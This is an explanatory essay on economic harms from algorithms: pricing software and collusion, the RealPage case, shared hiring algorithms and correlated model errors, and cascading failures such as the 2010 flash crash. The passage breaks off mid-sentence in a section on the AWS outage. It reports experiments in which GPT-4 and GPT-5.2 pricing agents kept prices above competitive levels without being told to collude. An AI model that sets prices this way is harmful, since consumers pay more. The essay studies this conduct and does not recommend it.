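Adoption raised margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, by about 15%. Stations without a local competitor saw no such increase. In markets with two or three stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if all of them adopted, so in a two-station market, adoption by one station alone made no difference. When all adopted, margins rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none did, according to Clark and Ershov. A notice for a later talk by Ershov, published by MSI (2024), puts the rise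 at 30%. (The figures of 9% for all competing stations and 28% for pairs, which people still often quote, come from a 2020 working paper.)

The pattern points to an effect on competition. Better demand forecasting alone should have helped a station regardless of what its neighbour used, and it should have helped local monopolists too. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment in the Q-learning experiment, although a simple rule to match the lowest nearby price would also produce it.

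In an early draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, and took this as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude. But a year has only about 8,800 hours, far too few for the Q-learning algorithms above to learn from scratch. If the software learned to collude, it must have learned faster or been trained on past data first, as vendors say theirs is.

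The researchers inferred which stations had adopted pricing algorithms, so they may have misclassified some. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Harrington (2024) reports that stations across Germany adopted software from one Danish company, a2i Systems. Some competing stations may therefore have used algorithms from the same vendor, which would raise different legal questions. The researchers know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any vendor or petrol brand.

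### Language models that set prices

A language model needs no special training to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed two copies of GPT-4 in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each copy received its product's cost, both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or price wars, or tell it that its competitor was a computer.

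They tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs for each. One repeated that the model should avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and noted that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The second set produced an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 0.55 on Calvano's scale. The first set produced much higher prices, some above the monopoly level, and profits close to those of a monopoly.

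A merchant could easily write either set of instructions without thinking about competition. Asking the model whether it would lead a seller to collude wouldn't help much. When the researchers asked ChatGPT this, the answer was no.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the models' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. The new prices were about four cents higher on average, on a product that costs $1. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The notes therefore affected prices, although part of the change may have come from erasing the model's other notes.

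The evidence that sellers punish price cuts is weaker. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, when one seller cut its price by ten cents, the other cut its own by only about one cent in the next period. Such a small reaction would hardly make undercutting unprofitable. When sellers with the two different sets of instructions competed, the one that priced lower also earned more. These models may keep prices high mainly because they tend to avoid price wars, in which case a more aggressive competitor could profit by undercutting them.

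In February 2026 the same researchers gave GPT-5.2 the instructions that had led to higher prices. It still priced well above the competitive level but earned less than GPT-4 had, with an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 0.43. In their 2025 test, an instruction to value early profits over later ones made almost no difference, even though it should weaken the threat of punishment.

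*Institutional AI* (2026) describes related behaviour in other kinds of market. In one set of experiments, firms run by language models sold several products and divided the market by each specialising in some of them. The paper also cites Affonso (2026), in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents, leaving the customers worse off. The sellers in all these experiments had no direct way to talk to each other, and collusion is easier for agents that can exchange messages.

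It is unclear how often firms use such systems to set prices. Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. They also cite a 2026 study which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing, but that could be because these firms made better forecasts or charged different customers different prices.

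### RealPage and rivals that share a vendor

Rivals can also end up with high prices when they all take pricing advice from the same company. If that company collects private data from each client and uses it to advise the others, it can coordinate them even if they never contact one another. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the company as the hub and its clients as the spokes. The algorithm's designer can build the coordination in, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn to collude by trial and error.

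The main American test of this idea has been the litigation against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to large landlords. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against the company in 2022 and 2023, according to Clark and Ershov. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states also sued. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases, and that the software used this information to recommend rents to all of them.

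RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025, subject to a court's approval. It promised not to use competing landlords' private data when recommending rents, and to train its models on private data only if that data was at least 12 months old. It also accepted a court-appointed monitor and agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. The settlement included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. A month earlier, more than two dozen landlords and property managers had agreed to pay over $141 million in total in the tenants' class action.

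Because these parties settled, the cases did not establish whether RealPage's system was illegal or how much it had raised rents. The terms bar the software from using the nonpublic rents that competing landlords currently charge, which shows what the government objected to. Landlords may still use software to set rents, and the software may still use publicly advertised rents.

Sharing a vendor does not by itself break the law. Guests of Las Vegas hotels brought a similar case over pricing software in 2023, but a federal appeals court upheld its dismissal in August 2025. The court held that competing hotels did not restrain trade merely by licensing the same company's software.

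Language models make it harder to distinguish independent software from shared software. The two sellers in the GPT-4 experiment used the same company's model and so shared its tendencies, but neither had access to the other's notes or sales.

### Laws on pricing software

Some American lawmakers have tried to make cases like the one against RealPage easier to bring. In January 2024 Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), the bill would have banned pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' non-public data, and let antitrust enforcers audit such software. Congress did not pass it, and states have acted first.

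| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Bans software that coordinates rents among landlords, and covers landlords who knowingly or recklessly use it | Signed in October 2025; took effect that December |
| California | Bans shared pricing algorithms in any industry when firms use them as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and bans coercing a firm to adopt the recommended price | Signed in October 2025; took effect in January 2026 |
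| Colorado | Would have restricted software that sets rents | Passed by the legislature; vetoed by the governor in May 2025 |

The New York law goes further than the RealPage settlement because it can apply even when the software uses only public data. RealPage challenged it in federal court in November 2025, arguing that rent recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment. California's law covers more industries but still requires an agreement or coercion. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, since a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action by the firms.

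Neither law targets two sellers whose separate algorithms learn to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov note that most countries' competition laws allow a firm to adopt pricing software independently, even if prices then rise. Courts have traditionally looked for communication between competitors, partly because they could not inspect the pricing strategy in a manager's head.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulation of its market, where they could force a price cut and watch the response. This test is harder to apply to a language model, because changing a few words in its instructions can change the prices it sets. Firms may still be held responsible for those prices. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a May 2026 speech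 quoted by Fish and colleagues.

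## Many institutions relying on the same algorithm

The dispute over RealPage concerned private data that landlords gave to a shared vendor. Institutions that share an algorithm can also cause harm when no data passes between them, because they all make the same mistakes. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from shared parts. In hiring, for example, more than 60 of the 100 largest American companies used screening algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, by May 2023, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

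The term "algorithmic monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a harvest if every field holds the same variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even under ordinary conditions, with no shock comparable to a crop disease, and even if it is more accurate than anything else its users have.

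### A more accurate ranking that leaves both firms worse off

Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to an employer, and two firms will hire one each. Neither firm knows the values. Each can use its own recruiter's ranking or a vendor's algorithm, which gives every client the same ranking. A coin toss decides which firm picks first, and each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

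Any of the rankings can contain errors. The probability of a ranking is proportional to q^d, where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, so a smaller q means greater accuracy. A recruiter, with q = 0.5, gets the whole order right 38% of the time, and the algorithm, with q = 0.46, gets it right 41% of the time. The table shows the average value of the candidate each firm hires.

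| | Firm B uses its recruiter | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses its recruiter | A: 1.241, B: 1.241 | A: 1.229, B: 1.277 |
| Firm A uses the algorithm | A: 1.277, B: 1.229 | A: 1.236, B: 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with 1.236 instead of 1.241. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every trip longer.

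The loss comes from the second hire. The firm that picks first gains from the algorithm, hiring a candidate worth 1.472 on average instead of 1.429. The second firm gets the runner-up on the same list, worth 1.000 on average, compared with 1.054 if the firms used separate recruiters. The difference arises mainly when the first firm wrongly hires the middle candidate, leaving the best one available. In that case, the algorithm's list puts the best candidate next only 68% of the time, while a second recruiter's independent ranking would put the best candidate above the worst 76% of the time.

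The general theorem needs two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy that disagree about who is best. On average, the first candidate on either list must be worth more than the second candidate on that list.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second must do better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

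If both conditions hold, then however accurate recruiters are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does. When both adopt it, their two hires are worth less in total than if both had used recruiters.

To see why, imagine an algorithm that starts out exactly as accurate as a recruiter and gradually improves. Suppose one firm already uses it. At first, by the first condition, the other firm does better with its own recruiter. Once the algorithm is nearly perfect, the other firm does better with the algorithm. At some level of accuracy in between, it does equally well with either. By the second condition, it does worse at that point than it would if both firms used their own recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, both firms will adopt it, even though both would still be better off if neither did.

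In the example, the firms are indifferent when q is about 0.468, and the loss disappears once q falls below about 0.450. The range is narrow, and the loss within it is small, about 0.5% at q = 0.46. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in a case with a different pattern of errors. They also describe a standard ranking model, Plackett-Luce, in which sharing makes no difference because, after the first pick, the rest of the list is as informative as a new one.

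Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in any equilibrium, the firms hire candidates worth at least half as much in total as they could under the best arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. In the example, the equilibrium total is 1.4% below that of the best arrangement, in which only one firm uses the algorithm. The proof assumes that each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, and that no candidate has a negative value. The second assumption can fail in practice, since a bad hire can cost a firm more than they produce. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the total can then be negative in equilibrium even when a better arrangement would make it positive.

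### Failing the same person

The theorem measures what employers lose. Applicants face a different risk, systemic rejection, in which every decision maker a person applies to turns that person down. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure for it called outcome homogenisation:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if the systems failed people independently).

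If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, independently of one another, 0.1% of applicants will be wrongly refused by all three. If the actual share is 0.5%, H is 0.5% divided by 0.1%, or 5. Dividing by the expected share separates a tendency to fail the same people from a high overall failure rate.

The researchers used H to test whether systems with shared parts fail the same people more often. In one experiment, they trained sets of models to predict different facts about the same individuals, such as whether a person in the US census data had a job or health insurance. The models in some sets learned from the same records, while those in other sets learned from separate records drawn from the same source. Both kinds of sets made almost the same number of errors, but in most tests the models with shared records concentrated their errors on fewer people. This gap closed as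 the datasets grew.

H was also higher for individuals than for racial groups. An audit that compares groups can therefore miss a person whom every system fails, if that person's group does about as well as the others.

The results for shared foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to many tasks) were mixed. Models that recognised earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities had less homogeneous errors when they were built on the same foundation model than when they were trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. In text tasks, the degree of homogenisation depended on how the developer adapted the foundation model. The number of components that systems share is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will fail the same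 person.

### Records from a hiring vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* is the first study to follow applicants across many employers that used one vendor's algorithms. The vendor, pymetrics, has applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. It builds a client's model by training it to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then marks each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The study's records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

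On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers treat this as a rejection, since a position drew about 2,400 applications and employers were unlikely to look at the ones not recommended. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% of people applying to four positions would have failed at all of them, as would about 0.02% of those applying to ten. These estimates are rough because rejection rates differed between positions. The study's own baseline uses each position's actual rate, and the observed rate of failing at every position was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. The observed figure for ten applications is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom got no recommendation.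 Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so the records cannot show how they would have fared elsewhere.

Few of the repeated rejections came from a single model. Although 42 models served more than one company, very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. The game results are a more likely source, because pymetrics kept them for 330 days and reused them for each new application. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, so different models were using much the same evidence about a person.

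For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications from fictitious people to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants who heard back from no company was close to what independent decisions would produce. Of those who applied to four positions, 28.9% heard back from none, compared with a baseline of 33.3%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. If some people are poorly suited to most of the jobs they apply for, careful employers with no software in common will also tend to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell whether the people with no recommendations would have done the jobs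 well. The records show that rejections from this vendor were correlated, but not how many were mistakes.

The researchers used a simulation to estimate how many applications a person would need to avoid being rejected everywhere. At their request, pymetrics ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. People don't apply for every job, so the researchers also drew random sets of positions each person might plausibly have applied for, based on where similar applicants had applied. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

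The same records show how combining results across a vendor's clients can hide discrimination. American regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White ones, which passes the test. But when the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

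### Different vendors with similar errors

Employers could try to avoid monoculture by buying from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much variety that would bring by comparing 71 language models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Part of the gap may exist because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would tend to choose the same one.

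Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A model from Google and one from the smaller firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. A buyer could not have known from the brand names that the second model would add almost nothing to the first.

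The overlap also weakens the common check of having one model grade another's answers. A grading model marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés for 30 real jobs. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. With one shared model the figure would be 75%, since every firm would interview the same quarter. Using different models therefore helps a great deal, but far less than independent judgements would. Some of the 20% were presumably poor fits for the job. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the amount of overlap among current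 ones may differ.

### Whether early crowding lasts

The hiring studies cover a single round of decisions. In a market, one round can affect the next, since a popular supplier may run out of capacity or raise its prices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated these reactions in a freight market. Fifty AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to send, chose among 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three firms, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room. The main experiments used a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and others used models from Anthropic and Google.

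On the first day, the three most popular carriers received 79% of the agents' first choices. In the market where the researchers compared all three companies' models, the models all had the same favourite, a cheap carrier with good ratings. By the end of the month, the top three carriers' share had fallen to about 42%, still above the 18% that random choice would have given them. Full carriers turned loads away, which sent agents to their second and third choices, and the favourite's prices rose until cost-conscious agents tried newcomers with no ratings. As the agents' choices spread out, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96, on a scale where a delivery was worth 1.2 to the customer.

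Dividing the agents among the three companies' models made no clear difference. In this comparison, the top three carriers received 41% of first choices with the mixture and 46% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. Showing agents each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the share to 29% and roughly doubled the customers' gain from trade, because agents stopped requesting carriers that were already full.

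Ezaki and colleagues treat the first-day crowding as an upper bound because all fifty agents had nearly identical instructions, which real companies' agents would not have. The crowding also depended on how many carriers each agent saw. The final share stayed near 30% when the list showed ten or fewer, and with Anthropic's model it stayed there even when the list showed all twenty.

### The case for monoculture

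A candidate who has accepted one job usually can't take a second. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) use this fact in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* to argue that critics have exaggerated the danger to applicants. Raghavan also helped prove the 2021 theorem.

If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill all of them, ten people will be left without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Someone rejected by one firm can still be hired by another using the same algorithm, because the first firm's top choice leaves the market and the runner-up becomes the next firm's top choice. Critics who imagine a fixed pass mark, below which nobody gets a job, are in effect assuming that separate algorithms create more jobs.

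A shared algorithm may still change *who* goes without. It seems more likely that one algorithm will be biased against a group than that all 90 will, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms can exclude people in other ways. For example, a candidate whom every firm ranks second can end up with nothing if each firm has a different favourite. If nothing is known about the algorithms, so that any ranking is as likely as any other, a given group is equally likely to be shut out under either system. Sharing one algorithm is more dangerous if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, and safer if none does.

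Kim and colleagues' simulations support part of this argument. When they gave 30 firms one job each and let applicants choose among offers, a shared model produced the best matches for the applicants who found work, because those applicants could choose from many offers. Applicants also gained less from applying to many firms. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. This helps people who lack the time to apply widely. The firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, as the 2021 theorem suggests. They did best with the latest models from several companies, whose accuracy made up for their overlapping errors.

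Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing one ordinary algorithm wastes information, but they think an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the separate assessments, can remedy this. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which every firm had its own imperfect estimate of each candidate's value. The firms hired the best people when they all used the average of these estimates. They did almost as well when each used its own estimate, and less well when they all shared one. In the example with three candidates, pooling the two recruiters' rankings optimally would bring both firms back to 1.241.

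The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a shared algorithm may stop learning about people it has underrated. Suppose a hiring platform shows recruiters a candidate a few times, nobody responds, and the platform drops the candidate from its results. It then collects no further evidence that could correct its mistake. If several platforms learn separately, another may get a response for the same person. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a simple choice between two options. Over a long enough period, people who always pick the option with the best record so far are more likely to miss the better one if they all share one record than if they are divided into groups with separate records.

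The problem is smaller in hiring, because firms can't all employ the top candidate and some have to try others. In simulations of repeated hiring, separate algorithms still did better than one ordinary shared algorithm, but an ensemble made better hires than either. Large platforms such as LinkedIn and Netflix also experiment by deliberately showing some results they expect to do less well.

### Replies and the proposal to randomise

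The argument about a fixed number of jobs is sound where the number is fixed. It is also consistent with the pymetrics records, which show who failed to get a recommendation but not who stayed out of work. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending, reasoning that lenders have a certain amount of money to lend, but they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. The argument doesn't apply where institutions have no quota to fill. If several banks use the same software to flag accounts for fraud, closing one customer's account doesn't necessarily make room for another's. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that even in hiring, employers that all pursue the same few candidates may fail to fill some posts.

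Another reply is that ten people out of work for a month each is a different outcome from one person out of work for ten months. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that long unemployment itself reduces a person's chances of an interview. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and experience, so the same people need not lose every year. They add that separate algorithms can also reject the same person repeatedly. But the pymetrics models used game results up to 330 days old, so an applicant who had played badly could do little to change those results for most of a year.

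The ensemble's proponents concede that it has a practical weakness, because someone has to keep collecting many employers' judgements, and employers buy screening software largely to avoid that work. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, since a firm that gathers information its rivals lack can hire good people they have overlooked. But the theorem shows that this incentive can fail. In the example, each firm gives up its own recruiter even though both would be better off if both kept theirs.

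Some critics want employers to randomise. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both studies led by Bommasani, argues that people rejected everywhere by a shared screening algorithm could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would spread the exclusion more evenly. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her proposal, each firm would add some randomness to its screening. Jain, Creel and Wilson make a similar case for randomising whenever institutions use machine learning to allocate scarce resources. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that people with somewhat weaker claims to a good should still have some chance of getting it.

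Suppose ten employers share an algorithm and each interviews 40 of the same 100 applicants. If they all take the top 40, the other 60 get no interviews. If each takes the top 35 and draws five more at random from the remaining 65, each of those 65 has a one in 13 chance with each employer, and a 55% chance of at least one interview across the ten. The applicants ranked 36th to 40th lose their guaranteed interviews, and the employers may end up interviewing weaker applicants. But the employers also learn how well some people with low scores do at interview.

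Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires this. Applicants are not equally qualified, and perhaps the jobs should go to those with the strongest claims. Even if everyone deserves some chance, giving people intermediate chances is not necessarily closer to the ideal. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin. They also think an interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, and the lottery creates no new jobs.

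The lottery would improve the accuracy of later decisions more than it would increase the number of people in work. It also has to be separate for each employer, because if the vendor drew the five names once and sent them to all ten employers, 60 people would again get no interviews.

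## Chain reactions between fast automated systems

Trading programs and cloud-computing services react to one another, often within milliseconds, whereas employers that share a screening algorithm make the same mistakes without reacting to one another. Systems are tightly coupled when the links between them are so close and fast that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

### Perrow's normal accidents

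The American sociologist Charles Perrow made tight coupling a central idea in the study of accidents with his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A minor cooling fault caused a relief valve to open, as it should have, but the valve then stuck open. A control-room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. It took them more than two hours to realize that the valve was open, and by then the core was badly damaged.

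Perrow argued that some accidents come from the structure of a system, and that two features together make them inevitable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. The other is tight coupling, which leaves no time to find out what is going on. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but its decisions can usually wait a week. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, however rare they are. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

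The main objection is that Perrow underrated how much safety depends on the people who run a system. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which seemed to have both features but had very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems and a habit of letting whoever knew most about a problem take charge. Critics add that better management could have prevented even Three Mile Island. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier and had misled the operators there too, but nobody passed the lesson on.

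A good decades-long record can't rule out a rare disaster, so the objection doesn't refute Perrow, but it does weaken his claim that accidents are inevitable. A more modest version of the claim is that a system's structure determines how far a small fault can spread and how long people have to stop it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the temporary loss at $1 trillion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together, and their staffs published the results as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

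The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. A mutual fund company, which the New York Times identified as Waddell & Reed, set out to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the order went through.

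A rule like this is meant to keep a large seller from swamping a quiet market. But the program's own sales, and the trades that follow from them, add to the volume it measures. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands five times within a minute as trading firms pass it to one another. Selling 1,000 contracts then creates 5,000 contracts of volume, and the program responds by selling another 450. The loop gain is 0.45, so the effect dies away, but the program still sells about 1.8 times as fast as it would if it counted only the volume it hadn't caused. If each contract changed hands 12 times, the gain would be 1.08, and the selling would keep speeding up until the program ran out of contracts.

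The regulators' timeline shows that the selling and the trading volume rose together. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and rarely hold large positions for long.

| New York time | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | Share prices are already down on fears about European debt. Waiting orders to buy E-minis total $2.65 billion, compared with nearly $6 billion that morning. |
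| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. Volume rises, so the program sells faster. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but their net holding grows by only about 200. Waiting orders to buy shrink to $58 million, and the price drops another 1.7%. |
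| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling, while prices are climbing rapidly. |

The fall reached ordinary shares through arbitrageurs, traders who profit when two versions of the same thing have different prices. They bought the cheap E-minis while selling either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds those shares.

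A second crisis then hit individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after large price moves so that staff could check for bad data and decide whether to continue. The systems paused, and a significant number of firms left the market altogether. Sell orders that would normally have traded near the last price were instead matched with "stub quotes", absurd prices such as one cent that dealers posted only because the rules required them always to quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

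Each firm had a good reason to pause trading, but when many paused at once, too few buyers remained. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 still sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price.

### Rival explanations of the crash

Much of the public blamed high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this with account-level records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, the most active of those that bought and sold constantly but held small positions. The trading pattern of these accounts did not change when prices fell.

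In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues remark that a reader shown the traders' holdings on the four days, without dates or prices, could not pick out the day of the crash. Together, the traders rarely held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. A program can therefore contribute to a crash while behaving exactly as it did the day before, so testing it on ordinary days is a poor safeguard.

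The earlier version includes evidence against these traders, despite the finding that their trading pattern did not change. On the three ordinary days, they made 34% of all purchases that accepted another trader's waiting offer, but 58% of such purchases among the last 100 contracts before the price rose. By buying first, they left slower dealers with the losses. The researchers argue that dealers respond by holding smaller reserves, which makes the market less able to absorb a large order. They could not measure the cost to dealers directly because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

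By their figures, investors who were reducing their holdings sold a net 83,599 contracts between 2:32 and the pause, while those adding to theirs bought a net 49,665. The fund company's program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, sales and purchases would have roughly matched if everyone else had acted the same.

In 2015 the US government named another culprit, Navinder Sarao, a trader working in London. It charged him with "spoofing", placing large orders and cancelling them before they trade to give a false impression of supply. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing in 2016, but the plea did not establish that he had caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) thought it highly unlikely that he had. His orders were far from the current price, and the researchers found that imbalances among such orders had little or no effect on later prices.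 But they could not rule out that some trading program was watching for distant orders and reacted badly to them.

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* by Menkveld and Yueshen points to the links between markets. About a dozen American exchanges traded the same shares, and arbitrageurs kept prices in line, which in effect let a seller on one exchange reach buyers on all of them. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices separated first also crashed first. At the worst point, E-minis were more than 1% cheaper than SPY, although both track the same index. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that selling in the cheaper market cost the large seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

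The evidence for this account is only suggestive, as its proponents acknowledge, but the account fits well with the regulators' version. The large order explains where the selling pressure came from, and the broken links help explain why buyers elsewhere did not relieve it. Of the proposed main causes, spoofing has the weakest support.

### Knight Capital, a failure inside one firm

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a fault that ran for about 45 minutes. The failure was about as fast as the flash crash, but the fault lay in one firm's software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back to 2003.

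Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function in this program called Power Peg, but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was full, and didn't retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers.

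When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. From 212 customer orders it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

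Knight's failure would have occurred whatever other firms' programs were doing. Someone at Knight could have found it by comparing the eight servers, or by checking the orders leaving the program against those entering it. A similar check on Waddell & Reed's program would not have revealed the crash, because the program sold at the rate it was set to and the damage depended on how everyone else responded.

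Knight's trades moved some prices by more than 10%, but other firms kept trading and Knight bore most of the loss. In 2010, by contrast, other firms' reactions spread the damage to shares that the fund company had never sold.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Systems that belong to one operator can also fail because of how they interact. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other businesses, disrupted its Northern Virginia region for over 14 hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the fault started with the programs that manage internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

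One program, the Planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive the database's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the latest plan into effect, so that the work continues if one copy fails. Late on 19 October, two of them interfered with each other:

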